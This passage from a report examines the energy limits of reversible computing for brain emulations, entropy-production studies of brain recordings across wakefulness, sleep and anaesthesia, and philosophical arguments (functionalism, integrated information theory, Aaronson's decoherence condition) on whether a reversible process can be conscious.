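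Hanson expected sensing to be the largest use of energy for agents in a world like ours. In this example, that would be true only if the machine had almost no friction and kept its history for more than three years. If the mind received 10^12 bits of raw data a second, the required history would fall to 1,000 seconds. Physical noise could matter much more than the senses. At 10^15 random bits a second, it would raise the minimum power to 2.9 microwatts, and keeping more history could not reduce power use by more than a factor of 100.

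### Frank and Hanson on the brain

The example treats a mind as a digital program, which might leave out something a living brain does. Michael Frank raised one possibility, nearly reversible chemistry, in a 2020 conversation with Open Philanthropy. A process that dissipates less than kT per operation could do useful work while adding little to a count of erased bits. His candidates were the near-equilibrium reactions that keep conditions inside a cell steady, and gradual changes related to learning. Subtle chemical effects might also alter the correlations between brain regions or add helpful noise.

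Frank first guessed that such effects, if they exist, would only slightly change the computing needed to simulate a brain. He leaned weakly towards thinking a digital model of cognition could leave them out, but as he isn't a neuroscientist, he wasn't confident either way. He contrasted the brain with engineered devices that use inertia to carry signals quickly with little loss. The brain relies on diffusion, which can't exploit inertia.

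If a model did need the chemistry, making it reversible might be easier in one respect. Frank pointed out that a computer can simulate a reversible physical system without much extra memory or many extra operations. The simplified nerve cell needed a history because its rules discard detail. A model that followed every molecule, including those that carry heat out of the brain, could in principle run backward without a history, but it would need vastly more operations than the simplified model for each second of thought.

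In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy of "ems", people who are computer emulations of particular human brains. He estimates that if all of a brain's heat came from erasing bits, each synapse would erase more than a million bits in the shortest time a neuron takes to react. Carlsmith's ceiling for the whole brain gives a similar figure. Dividing 7 × 10^21 erasures a second among 10^14 synapses gives 70 million a second per synapse, or about a million every 15 milliseconds. Hanson doubts that a synapse does anything equivalent to a million logical operations in that time. He concludes that nearly all of the brain's erasure has nothing to do with logic, and that an em running at human speed on reversible hardware would need far less than 20 watts.

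The conclusion agrees with the estimates in the first section, which were far below 20 watts without any reversible logic. Hanson's comparison is therefore evidence that brains are wasteful, but it can't show how much additional energy reversible hardware would save.

### Why ems would use slow circuits

A reversible circuit loses less energy per operation when it runs slowly, but the owner then needs more circuits to do the same work. Hanson (2013), in *A Future Of Pipes*, works out the best compromise. Let p be the cost of having one processor for a given time, and let qs² be the cost of its energy and cooling at speed s. Each unit of computing then costs

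p/s + qs.

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, at s = √(p/q). Half the money then goes to hardware and half to energy and cooling.

The formula implies that ems would still use a noticeable amount of energy even if physics didn't require it. If hardware became four times cheaper, the best speed, the energy per operation and the total cost per operation would all halve. The energy per operation would get close to zero only if hardware became almost free compared with energy.

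Hanson thinks that matter for building computers will be much more plentiful than energy to run them. He cites a calculation that molecular-scale machines at maximum output would use about 10 watts per cubic centimetre. At that rate, a city of these machines 100 metres tall and 10 kilometres on each side could use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Slower circuits would let the same energy run much more hardware.

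Slow circuits don't necessarily make a mind slow, because brain simulation is highly parallel. Hanson expects a typical em to think 1,000 times faster than a human, but an em at human speed could run on circuits that are slow by the standards of today's chips. If the program updated each simulated cell 100 times a second, and each circuit ramp took 10 microseconds, there would be time for 1,000 ramps in a row per update (a new calculation).

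AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that an em running at half speed needs half as much computing power but about the same amount of memory. Slowing down therefore saves little once memory is the main expense. A reversible em might reach that point sooner, because it has to store a history as well as its own state. At half speed, the machine in the example would have to hold its 10^20 bits for twice as long.

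According to Hanson, reversible ems would also coordinate to reverse the messages between them within an agreed period. This would suit ems that deal mainly with each other, but it would not help with information from the physical world.

His predicted dates have been too early. In 1992, he expected the average loss per logic operation to fall below one bit by 2015, assuming it kept falling tenfold every five years. In 2013, he predicted the change for around 2035. Conventional chips still use about a million times the Landauer limit per switch, and closing that gap at the pace he assumed in 1992 would take another 30 years. The argument for running slowly doesn't depend on the date, since adiabatic switching can save energy in silicon long before chips reach the limit.

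### Neural networks that preserve information

Artificial neural networks provide limited evidence about how much information a complicated program loses. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) studied transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer divides a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, turns each token into a list of numbers, and updates these lists in a series of layers. Some operations within a layer give the same result for different inputs, but Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the map from prompts to the last token's final list is injective, meaning that different prompts always give different lists.

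The proof treats the distance between the results for two prompts as a function of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behavior. Because the network's operations are smooth in a strict mathematical sense, that distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly chosen weights have zero probability of being in it. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different results. They showed that ordinary training doesn't move a network into that small set. They also ran billions of tests on six language models without finding two prompts that gave the same result.

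A reversible machine can clear a transformer's intermediate results without this theorem. They all follow from the prompt and the weights, so Bennett's method can uncompute them. Injectivity matters for the prompt itself, which the machine would otherwise have to keep or erase. If the result determines the prompt, the machine might clear the prompt too. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote a program, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt by trying possible tokens at each position until the numbers match. But SIPIT needs the lists for every position, and the team left efficient recovery from the final list alone to future work. Clearing the prompt would save little anyway, since a prompt of 1,000 tokens, at 16 bits each, contains only 16,000 bits.

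An injective map guarantees only that the information survives somewhere in the whole state, not that each step is reversible. Suppose a program passes on a and b unchanged and uses copies of them to compute a AND b. The whole program is injective, but a circuit that clears the copies without using the originals still dissipates the heat required by Landauer's principle. The multiplications and additions inside a transformer layer can lose information locally in the same way. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) explains that transformers are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, but are invertible if the inputs are restricted to real language. To benefit from this, an engineer would have to design every gate around the states that can occur, as in Frank's generalized reversible computing.

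The theorem also assumes exact numbers. Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that rounding can make two prompts collide, and for long enough prompts, collisions are unavoidable. Suppose the final list has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, and the model has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens. The list can then take 2^65,536 different values, exactly the number of possible 4,096-token prompts. With one more token, there are more prompts than values, so some prompts must produce the same list (a new calculation with round figures). Billions of tests would almost certainly miss these collisions, because any given pair is so unlikely to collide.

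Engineers can also design networks in which every layer is reversible. One common design splits a layer's numbers into two halves, x₁ and x₂, and computes

y₁ = x₁ + F(x₂), then y₂ = x₂ + G(y₁),

where F and G can be any functions. The inverse is x₂ = y₂ − G(y₁), then x₁ = y₁ − F(x₂). Like a Toffoli gate, each half-step changes one part of the data by an amount that depends only on a part it leaves alone. The machine can therefore uncompute its work on F and G straight away. The reversal is exact if the arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a maximum, but ordinary rounding would spoil it. In a closed world, a mind built from such layers would need no long history. An emulation, however, has to follow the rules of the brain it copies, and those rules may not take this form.

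## What brain recordings show about irreversibility and consciousness

A reversible emulation might leave out anything a conscious brain does that depends on losing information. Since 2020, several research groups have compared recordings of brain activity played forward and backward. The two directions usually differ more when the subject is awake than in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. This fits the claim that consciousness requires an irreversible process, but the recordings don't measure information loss.

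### Detailed balance

A system obeys detailed balance if, for every pair of states, it moves from the first to the second as often as from the second to the first. Suppose a token moves around a circle with three positions, A, B and C, in clockwise order. If it steps clockwise and anticlockwise equally often, a film of it looks much the same played forwards or backwards. If two steps out of three are clockwise, the token moves from A to B twice as often as from B to A, and a viewer could soon tell which way the film was running.

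The usual measure of this imbalance is

S = Σ P_ij log₂(P_ij / P_ji),

where P_ij is the share of all recorded steps that go from state i to state j. For the lopsided token, each clockwise step has a share of 2/9 and each anticlockwise step 1/9, so S is 1/3 of a bit per step. For the balanced token it is zero. Lynn, Cornblath and colleagues (2020), in *Broken detailed balance and entropy production in the human brain*, call S the information entropy production. In a system that heat jostles at random, it sets a lower bound on the physical entropy production.

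A brain has too many states to count, so researchers group similar ones together. Grouping can hide an imbalance but can't create one. Someone who couldn't tell B from C would see the token leave A exactly as often as it returned, and would calculate an S of zero. An estimate from grouped states is therefore itself a lower bound on what a finer description would give.

### People awake in a scanner

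Lynn and colleagues used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, to study 590 healthy adults at rest and during seven tasks. They divided the cortex into 100 regions and used 176 measurements per person for each task, taken 0.72 seconds apart. A clustering program sorted the patterns of activity into eight states. With more than eight states, some transitions between them never occurred in the data.

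At rest, the brain came close to detailed balance. Entropy production was higher in every task and reached 20 times the resting value in the task that involved moving parts of the body. Across tasks, each prompted response added about 0.07 bits. The brain produced about twice as much entropy during a harder version of a memory task as during an easier one, a difference of 0.02 bits a second, although both required the same number of responses. Head movement didn't explain the results, and the imbalance vanished when the researchers shuffled the measurements.

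All 590 people were awake, even when resting. The measure can therefore change 20-fold while someone stays conscious, so it can't be a simple gauge of how conscious a person is. The comparison between tasks is also open to doubt. Lynn and colleagues found roughly the same ranking of tasks with different numbers of clusters, but *Distinct weak antisymmetric interactions shape human brain functions as probability fluxes* (2025) found that the differences between tasks depended on that number. The paper also cautions against such comparisons because the estimates are lower bounds, and a higher lower bound for one task doesn't prove that its true entropy production is higher.

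### Sleep and anaesthesia

Sanz Perl, Bocaccio and colleagues (2020), in *Non-equilibrium brain dynamics as a signature of consciousness*, compared wakefulness with unconsciousness using recordings from 128 electrodes on the surface of monkeys' brains. They reduced the recordings to the two main patterns of variation, divided the resulting plane into a 10-by-10 grid, and estimated entropy production from the number of moves between squares. Entropy production was lower in deep sleep than in wakefulness, and also lower under propofol, ketamine, and ketamine combined with the sedative medetomidine. Most of the differences remained significant on grids of 36 to 400 squares.

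The samples were small, and repeated sessions with the same animal aren't independent. The sleep data came from two monkeys over 21 sessions, and the monkeys were awake in eight of them. Propofol and ketamine were each tested on two monkeys, with four sessions of anaesthesia, and the combination was tested on four monkeys, with 11 sessions.

The team also studied 15 people, but fMRI takes too few measurements to fill such a grid, so they fitted a computer model to the scans and used it to generate up to 30,000 measurements per region. The simulated activity was closer to detailed balance in the two deeper stages of sleep and under propofol, but not in the lightest stage of sleep. This is weaker evidence than the monkey recordings because the model was fitted to correlations between regions at the same moment. Those correlations are the same whether a recording is played forward or backward,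 so the direction of time in the simulated activity came from the model's equations.

Alethia de la Fuente, Zamberlan and colleagues (2023), in *Temporal irreversibility of neural dynamics as a signature of consciousness*, trained neural networks to tell whether a recording of a monkey's brain activity was running forward or backward, without sorting the activity into states. The networks were highly accurate for wakefulness and less accurate for deep sleep and ketamine anaesthesia. Separately trained networks also agreed less often in those two conditions. The most useful clues were transitions between rhythms of about 20 cycles a second and rhythms above 40.

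Studies of other species found a similar pattern. *The temporal asymmetry of cortical dynamics as a signature of brain states* reports that irreversibility in rats was highest in wakefulness and lowest in deep anaesthesia, and an abstract in *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2020) reports that anaesthesia reduced temporal asymmetry in fruit flies. In people, *Entropy production of Multivariate Ornstein-Uhlenbeck processes correlates with consciousness levels* (2022) found that entropy production fell steadily from wakefulness to deep sleep, again using a model fitted to fMRI. The abstract of *The INSIDEOUT framework provides precise signatures* seems to disagree, reporting "lower levels of reversibility" for monkeys in deep sleep and anaesthesia. This is probably a mistake in the wording, since the rat study used the same method and found the usual pattern.

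The changes might partly reflect slower brain rhythms. Sekizawa, Ito and Oizumi (2023), in *Decomposing Thermodynamic Dissipation of Linear Langevin Systems via Oscillatory Modes*, showed that in a linear model, each rhythm contributes to entropy production in proportion to its intensity times the square of its frequency, so a 2-hertz wave contributes a ninth as much as a 6-hertz wave of the same intensity. In anaesthetized monkeys, the contribution from slow delta waves rose and that from faster theta waves fell. But Sanz Perl and colleagues found no significant correlation between entropy production and the strength of any of four frequency bands.

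### Patients, dreams and seizures

Studies of people with severe brain injuries mostly find that brain activity is less irreversible when consciousness is impaired. G-Guzmán, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2023), in *The lack of temporal brain dynamics asymmetry*, link impaired consciousness to a loss of time asymmetry. *Dynamics of EEG Microstates Change Across the Spectrum of Disorders of Consciousness* reports that EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp, showed lower entropy production in three groups of patients than in healthy people, although each group included a few patients with higher values.

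The overlap between groups can be large. In *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*, average irreversibility was 0.034 for 13 healthy people, 0.021 for 11 minimally conscious patients and 0.014 for 10 unresponsive patients. The standard deviation among the healthy values was 0.036, larger than any gap between the group averages. The values also came from ten simulated runs per person, and ten runs of one person's model are weaker evidence than data from ten people.

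*Thermodynamics of consciousness* (Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues, 2026) is the most informative recent study. It used another measure of distance from equilibrium. At equilibrium, a system's spontaneous fluctuations determine how it will respond to a small push. The researchers fitted a model to each recording and calculated how far the model's response departed from that rule. In eight mice, the departure shrank as anaesthesia deepened. It also separated responsive from unresponsive people almost perfectly in 17 patients whose diagnoses the analysts didn't know. In nine other patients, with brain damage from lack of oxygen, the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

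A more useful test involved fifteen healthy volunteers, five given xenon, five propofol and five ketamine. All became unresponsive, but those given ketamine later described vivid dreams, while the others reported no experience. The departure from equilibrium stayed high under ketamine, and every recording made under ketamine or during wakefulness scored higher than every recording made under xenon or propofol. The measure therefore detected more than whether people could respond. However, only the dreamers received ketamine, so the drug itself might explain the difference.

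The result also makes the monkey studies harder to interpret, because ketamine lowered irreversibility in monkeys. The doses and measures differed, and monkeys cannot report whether they were dreaming.

Other cases don't fit a simple link with consciousness. *Time Irreversibility of Resting-State Activity in the Healthy Brain and Pathology* describes three studies that found increased irreversibility during epileptic seizures, many of which impair awareness. *Nonequilibrium physics of brain dynamics* (2025) lists psychedelic drugs among the conditions that lower irreversibility, although people taking them have vivid experiences. *LSD flattens the hierarchy of directed information flow in fast whole-brain dynamics* reports that nearly all studies find that these drugs increase the entropy of brain activity. That entropy measures how varied the activity is, whereas entropy production measures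 how much its order in time matters.

### A reversible program that looks irreversible

Even if irreversibility in brain recordings correlated perfectly with consciousness, that wouldn't show that a conscious brain must erase information. A machine with six cells, devised for this report, serves as an example. Three visible cells form a ring with positions A, B and C, and one of them holds a 1. Three hidden cells form another ring and start with the values 1, 1 and 0. At each tick, the visible 1 moves clockwise if the first hidden cell holds 1, and anticlockwise if it holds 0. The hidden ring then turns one place to the left.

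| Tick | Hidden cells | Position of the visible 1 | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | A | Clockwise |
| 1 | 101 | B | Clockwise |
| 2 | 011 | C | Anticlockwise |
| 3 | 110 | B | Clockwise |
| 4 | 101 | C | Clockwise |
| 5 | 011 | A | Anticlockwise |
| 6 | 110 | C | Clockwise |
| 7 | 101 | A | Clockwise |
| 8 | 011 | B | Anticlockwise |
| 9 | 110 | A | Same as tick 0 |

The machine is logically reversible because you can recover its previous state by turning the hidden ring back one place, reading its first cell, and moving the visible 1 the opposite way. But an observer who sees only the visible ring counts two moves from A to B for every move from B to A, and the same imbalance for the other pairs. The formula gives 1/3 of a bit per tick, the same as for the lopsided token, although the machine erases nothing.

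An observer who could see all six cells would find even less balance, because the nine states always follow one another in the same order. No transition occurs in reverse, so the formula gives infinity. Lynn and colleagues acknowledge that deterministic systems trivially break detailed balance, and they intend their method for random systems.

The machine doesn't violate the lower bound on physical entropy production, because that bound applies to systems jostled by heat under constant conditions. A clock drives every step of this machine, and running the clock in reverse would take it back through the same states. With a slow enough clock, the machine could lose as little energy per tick as desired.

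In Bennett's Brownian computer, where random thermal motion moves the parts, the formula can give the actual energy lost. But that energy goes into driving the computation forward, and a reversible program has to be driven forward too.

The opposite mistake, missing erasure that does occur, is also possible. Suppose that at every tick a machine overwrites its visible bit with a random bit from outside. The machine erases a bit every tick, but the estimated entropy production is zero because the visible bit changes from 0 to 1 as often as from 1 to 0.

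A reversible emulation running forward would produce the same simulated brain activity as an ordinary one, so both would give the same estimate of entropy production. The estimate therefore can't be used to tell whether the underlying program keeps a history or erases information as it goes.

### The gap between recorded entropy and heat

In the Lynn study, entropy production was twice as high during the harder memory task as during the easier one, a difference of 0.02 bits a second, so the rate for the harder task was about 0.04 bits a second. At body temperature, that corresponds to about 10^-22 watts. A brain uses about 20 watts, roughly 10^23 times as much (new calculations).

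Most of the gap comes from the chemical reactions that keep cells alive and ready to fire. The scans' eight patterns of blood oxygen, sampled every 0.72 seconds, contain almost no information about these reactions, which use energy even when the overall pattern doesn't change. Sanz Perl and colleagues suggest that an unconscious brain could obey detailed balance at large scales while its cells remain far from equilibrium.

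The method also can't produce an estimate much above 17 bits per measurement. The scans provide about 100,000 measurements per task, so no transition can outnumber its reverse by much more than 100,000 to one. To account for the brain's 20 watts, the estimate would have to reach about 5 × 10^21 bits per measurement (new calculations). The gap between the estimate and the brain's power use therefore doesn't show that the brain wastes nearly all its energy or that thought requires very little. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues also state that their figures are not direct measurements of physical dissipation.

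### What would test necessity

To test whether large-scale irreversibility matters to human consciousness, an experiment could change the irreversibility while leaving brain rhythms and the complexity of activity alone. If people's experience also changed, that would be better evidence than a correlation. Clear reports of experience during activity that obeyed detailed balance at the same scale would count against the idea. In the fMRI data, brain activity in people at rest already comes close to detailed balance, though finer recordings might reveal an imbalance that the scans miss.

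Neither result would show whether experience requires erasure. To test that, researchers would need to compare systems that perform the same computation with and without losing information. Living brains can't provide this comparison, because their cells dissipate energy whether or not the brain is conscious. Two emulations could, but they would give identical reports about their experiences, so deciding whether they differ in consciousness would depend on a theory of which physical differences matter to it.

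## Arguments over whether a reversible process can be conscious

Someone who doubts that a reversible emulation could be conscious might think that a conscious computation can't be logically reversible, that its hardware must release heat, or that it must take part in the arrow of time, the difference between past and future that lets eggs break but never reassemble.

These are separate claims. An adiabatic chip running Bennett's program is logically reversible but still gives off heat. The slow piston erases a bit but creates no net entropy. A frictionless counter loses no information or energy, yet it can keep a record of the past and not of the future. The claims also differ in what they imply about energy. If each second of experience required a certain number of erasures, the Landauer limit would normally set a minimum energy per mind-second. If it required only that some heat be released,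 the minimum would depend on the amount, which a theory of consciousness would have to specify.

### A mind with a history attached

Functionalists hold that a pain or a thought is defined by its causes and effects in a system. On their view, the material doesn't matter, so a computer running the right program would be conscious.

Bennett's construction gives a functionalist no obvious reason to treat a reversible machine differently from an irreversible one. During the machine's forward run, the working tape passes through the same states as in the original program, in the same order and by the same rule. Functionalists usually also care how a system would have responded to other inputs, because a recording of a mind would go through the right states too. Bennett's machine matches the original program in this respect as well, since it reproduces the program's behavior for every input.

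The only addition is the history tape, and it is hard to see how that could remove experience. During the forward run, the machine writes to the history tape, but nothing already written there affects the working tape. The simulated mind can't consult the history and forgets things as usual.

Suppose an ordinary emulation had a printer that logged every step (an example devised for this report). The computer and the paper together would be logically reversible. Burning the paper a year later would destroy that reversibility. Anyone who thinks experience requires erasure would have to say that whether the emulation had experiences depends on whether the printer was on, or even on what happened to the paper a year later.

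They would also have to say where the conscious system ends. When Alice resets her copy of a bit while Bob keeps his, Alice's machine loses information, but the two machines together do not. The same is true of an ordinary chip and the air around it. As far as physicists know, the fundamental laws preserve information, so an erased bit survives in the motions of nearby atoms. An ordinary emulation therefore leaves a history too. The remaining difference is that only the reversible emulation's history can be recovered in practice, which is closer to a claim about the arrow of time than about logic.

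The functionalist argument assumes that the original program would be conscious, and it covers only machines that reproduce that program's states. A network built from reversible layers would go through different states, so a functionalist would have to assess it separately. The argument also leaves open whether the backward run adds any experience.

### Integrated information theory

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi rejects the functionalist's starting point. In his integrated information theory, first proposed in 2004, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects inside a system, whatever program it runs. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), reflects how much information the system's present state contains about its previous and next states, and how much of that information is lost when the system is divided into parts.

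This definition of Φ does not count against reversibility. You can determine a reversible device's previous state exactly from its current one, so Φ depends on how the device is wired.

In another example devised for this report, two cells each hold a bit. The pair is reversible whether each cell flips its own value at every tick or the two swap values. If each flips its own, separating the cells changes nothing, so Φ is zero. If they swap, each cell's next value depends entirely on the other, and separating them destroys that information. Bennett's history tape doesn't act on the working memory during the forward run, so the theory would probably place it outside the conscious system.

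Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch are much more sceptical about digital hardware in general. They argue that a conventional computer would have almost no Φ even while running a perfect emulation of a brain, because its transistors form many small groups with little influence on one another. A reversible chip with a similar layout would also have almost no Φ. Adiabatic circuits contain some extra loops, because the stages of a shift register control each other's charging, but these loops connect only neighbouring stages. Finding out whether they produce a large Φ would require a calculation for the whole chip.

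Φ has no term for heat, so integrated information theory sets no minimum energy for an experience. The theory is also one of the most disputed in the field. Critics object that a simple grid of logic gates can have a very high Φ while doing nothing intelligent, and Tononi accepts this implication.

### Memory without heat

Several physicists have tried to use the heat that memory produces to explain why people remember the past but not the future. Stephen Hawking, David Wolpert and others argued that a realistic memory must allow erasure, which is irreversible, so memory can work only in the direction in which entropy rises. Wolpert's standard example was photographic film, which needs careful preparation and records an image through chemical reactions that don't run backward. If this argument is right, a mind that never erased anything might have no sense of the past.

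Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, reach the same conclusion about the direction of memory without relying on erasure. They imagine a sealed box with two chambers joined by a small gap. A frictionless rotor in the gap turns one place forward when a particle crosses from left to right, and one place back when a particle crosses the other way. Suppose 900 particles start on the left and 100 on the right. When the rotor has advanced 300 places, it records a net 300 crossings to the right. No information is lost in the box, and no heat escapes from it.

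In principle, the rotor also indicates the future. If it will stand at 400 an hour from now, a reading of 300 means that a net 100 crossings are still to come. Mlodinow and Brun explain how this differs from recording the past by asking what happens if someone nudges the particles. After a nudge at the start, the particles take different paths, but the rotor still counts them correctly. If someone instead nudges them slightly at the end and runs the laws of motion backward, the particles stay roughly evenly spread, because they return to their uneven start only if every particle has exactly the right position and speed. The rotor could therefore serve as a memory of the future for only one exact arrangement of particles. Mlodinow and Brun compare this to a camera chip that could photograph only one scene, which hardly anyone would call a memory.

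A reversible machine's memory doesn't have to start blank. If the memory holds 0110, the machine can store 1100 by flipping each bit where the new data has a 1, which gives 1010. Anyone who knows the old contents can then flip each bit where they had a 1 and read 1100. Reading the new data requires the old contents to be available somewhere, but storing it erases nothing.

A reversible mind could therefore remember its past without releasing heat. It would remember the past rather than the future because the world it remembers began in an unusually ordered state. Mlodinow and Brun expect the same to hold for quantum memories but leave the proof to future work.

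In *Does a Computer have an Arrow of Time?*, Maroney (2007) goes further in separating computation from entropy. He was responding to Lawrence Schulman, who had used Landauer's principle to argue that a computer's arrow of time must match the thermodynamic one. Maroney asks whether a computer could run in a universe where entropy falls.

A film of an ordinary computer played backward doesn't show an ordinary computer. A reset turns both 0 and 1 into 0, so in the reversed film a 0 sometimes becomes 0 and sometimes 1, with nothing to determine which. Maroney solves this by starting with a machine that performs these random operations in our universe and reversing the film of that machine.

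| Film | Entropy | What happens to the bit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary computer | Rises | 0 or 1 becomes 0 |
| The same film, reversed | Falls | 0 becomes 0 or 1 |
| Machine built to randomize | Rises | 0 becomes 0 or 1 |
| That film, reversed | Falls | 0 or 1 becomes 0 |

The last row describes a reset that works in a universe where entropy falls. Maroney shows that the same method works for any sequence of logical operations. Landauer's principle is also reversed there, so kT ln 2 is the most heat that erasing a random bit can release, instead of the least. The heat therefore depends on the universe the computer runs in as well as on the logic.

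A universe like that would need extremely precise arrangements of its particles, and a small disturbance would ruin them, so its computers would fail Mlodinow and Brun's test for memory. But the argument is still a problem for anyone who thinks both that experience depends only on computation and that its direction must follow entropy. Maroney concludes that at least one of these is false. He suggests that the felt direction of time might instead come from the chemistry that keeps living things far from equilibrium. If so, consciousness might require heat, but an ordinary emulation would be no more likely to be conscious than a reversible one, because neither contains that chemistry.

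### Aaronson's condition

In his 2014 talk *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposes a stricter link between consciousness and the arrow of time. He suggests that a conscious system must continually and irreversibly amplify microscopic fluctuations into stable, large-scale records that others could copy. This involves decoherence, the practically irreversible spread of information about a quantum system into its surroundings. When a system is in a superposition, a combination of several alternatives, decoherence stops those alternatives from interfering with one another. Aaronson offers this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for consciousness. He sees no evidence that the brain is a quantum computer.

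The proposal grew out of puzzles for the view that any suitable computation is conscious. If each person on Earth simulated one neuron of a brain by passing slips of paper, and a second of thought took years, would a new mind exist? Would a gigantic table listing the brain's response to every possible series of inputs be conscious, even if no one looked anything up in it? If a computer ran an emulation three times and took a majority vote to catch errors, would there be three minds?

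Another case, from Aaronson's former student Andy Drucker, uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A computer could run an encrypted emulation while the only key was in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer would seem to be turning one random string into another.

Aaronson's "Vaidman brain" adapts a quantum method for finding out whether a package contains a bomb without setting it off. The questioner puts the emulation into a superposition of running and not running, with only a small amplitude ε for running. Getting a yes-or-no answer takes about 1/ε repetitions. If the answer is yes, each repetition runs the emulation with probability ε², because the probability of an outcome is the square of its amplitude, so the total probability is about ε. With ε at 0.001, the questioner would repeat the process about 1,000 times,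 with a one-in-a-million chance of running the emulation each time, and could learn its answer with only about a one-in-a-thousand chance that it ever ran.

To deal with such cases, Aaronson asks whether a system has a "clean digital abstraction layer". This is a large-scale description that an outsider could obtain without destroying the system and use to predict its behaviour very accurately, treating any quantum effects as ordinary random noise. A computer has one because its voltages are enough to predict what it will do. A Geiger counter also has one, even though it amplifies microscopic events, because a second counter would click with the same statistics.

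Aaronson thinks it is an open question whether a brain has a clean digital abstraction layer, meaning a level of description that could be copied and simulated without tracking the microscopic physics beneath it. Predicting a particular person might require microscopic details that no one could measure without damaging the brain. Quantum mechanics also forbids making an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so a conscious system might be impossible to clone.

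These conditions, if right, would resolve most of the puzzles. The lookup table and the planet-wide simulation would not be conscious unless someone built them without a clean layer. Three runs would count as three minds only if each involved its own decoherence. Encryption would probably fail, because the microscopic fluctuations would not be encrypted. A quantum computer that ran an emulation and then perfectly undid it would have to prevent decoherence throughout, so the emulation would not be conscious.

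Aaronson admits that he finds no a priori argument for the condition convincing. He defends it on the grounds that it solves so many puzzles at once. That is weak support, since any rule that excludes every awkward case from consciousness will seem to solve them. One commenter on the talk also pointed out that some of the puzzles arise for biological minds. Brains in vats, each unsure which one it was, would raise the same questions about probability as digital copies.

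Aaronson also has a moral motive. He wants a dividing line based on facts anyone could check, so that people couldn't use it to dismiss intelligent aliens or a disliked minority as unconscious. Copying seems relevant to him because the owner of a digital mind could restore it from a backup after "killing" it. But being able to repair a harm doesn't show that nobody felt it. Another commenter objected that suffering doesn't become unreal when the evidence disappears. Aaronson replied that ordinary loss of evidence isn't enough to make it unreal. His exception covers only cases in which physical law rules out any remaining trace. If a supernova destroyed the Earth, faint light travelling through space would still carry traces of what happened there, and the suffering would have been real.

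A further objection is that an emulation would talk about its consciousness just as a person does. If it isn't conscious, then whatever makes people talk about consciousness apparently has nothing to do with being conscious. The commenter Dan Haffey proposed testing this by raising emulations from infancy without mentioning consciousness to them. Aaronson agreed that his view would be much weaker if they developed the same ideas about consciousness as people, even after learning that anyone could copy them. He guessed that learning this would change their opinions almost beyond recognition, though he couldn't say how.

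### Isolated rooms

Luke Somers, another commenter, devised a case in which the same events could turn out to be either reversible or irreversible. A quantum computer simulates Alice and a sealed room around her. As Alice thinks, she discards information into the room, taking in blank bits and returning used ones. At some point, a random quantum event determines whether the room opens and its waste escapes into space, or the computer runs everything backward to the beginning.

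Up to that moment, Alice's history is the same in both cases. Somers argues that it makes no sense to call her conscious in one and unconscious in the other. He concludes that consciousness depends on whether a process is irreversible locally, from where Alice is, and not on what happens to the waste later.

Aaronson had already answered a similar question about a quantum computer with a movable mirror. In one position, the mirror reflected escaping light back into the machine, which kept everything reversible, and in the other it let the light go. He said that if someone could have restored the original state, even if they never did, this suggested there was no consciousness. In *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, a discussion of the talk on the forum LessWrong, Somers replied that his case was different because the machine with the mirror does nothing irreversible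 until the light escapes, whereas Alice is discarding information the whole time.

Alice's room does the same job as the history tape in Bennett's machine. It takes in information that the working memory discards, it has to start with plenty of blank bits, and the machine can later run backward to clear it. If losing information to the room is enough for Alice to meet his local version of the condition, then losing it to a history tape should be enough for a reversible emulation. The condition would then set no minimum energy, because the machine could recover the blank bits afterwards.

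Another problem for Aaronson's own version is that in a universe with a reflecting boundary, no light would ever escape, and over an immense time every process would undo itself. Strictly speaking, nothing there would be irreversible, so nobody would be conscious. Aaronson answers that our universe seems to be expanding in a way that carries some light permanently out of reach. He accepts that, in principle, deciding whether something was conscious might require looking billions of years ahead. Somers's local version avoids this problem because it counts people in the closed universe as conscious until their own waste heat kills them, long before anything reverses.

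The LessWrong discussion also includes a thought experiment in which an emulated person in a sealed simulation has to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The experimenter records the proof and then reverses the whole simulation. One participant objected that extracting any output is irreversible, but Bennett's copying step extracts an answer without erasing anything. The objection does apply to a quantum simulation in which the person is in a superposition of writing different proofs, because recording one would spoil the superposition and the reversal would no longer restore the starting state.

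### Would a warm, leaky chip qualify?

A real reversible chip would leak a little heat and light that nobody could fully recover, but this wouldn't satisfy Aaronson's condition. When a commenter asked whether one escaping photon could make a quantum computer conscious, he said it would carry away too little information to matter. More leakage wouldn't be enough either. He pointed out that an ordinary laptop produces plenty of heat and decoherence, but its microscopic activity has no effect on what its programs do. An outsider could measure the voltages and build a copy that behaved identically.

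The same is true of a reversible chip, however warm it is. Aaronson's condition therefore excludes both ordinary and reversible digital emulations. He allows that an artificial machine might qualify if microscopic accidents affected its behaviour so much that nobody could predict that behaviour, even statistically, without taking the machine apart.

Such a machine would need a minimum amount of energy because it couldn't uncompute the amplified fluctuations, just as an emulation couldn't uncompute random numbers from a physical source. A mind that amplified R random bits a second would need a power of at least R × kT ln 2. At 10^15 bits a second, the rate considered earlier for synaptic noise, a kilowatt-hour could run the mind for about 40,000 years. If 1,000 bits a second were enough, it could run the mind for about 40 quadrillion years (new calculations).

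The actual figure would be higher, because amplification spreads copies of each bit into many places, and nobody could bring those copies back together to cancel them. But Aaronson's proposal doesn't include a value for R, so the condition implies only that the minimum is above zero.

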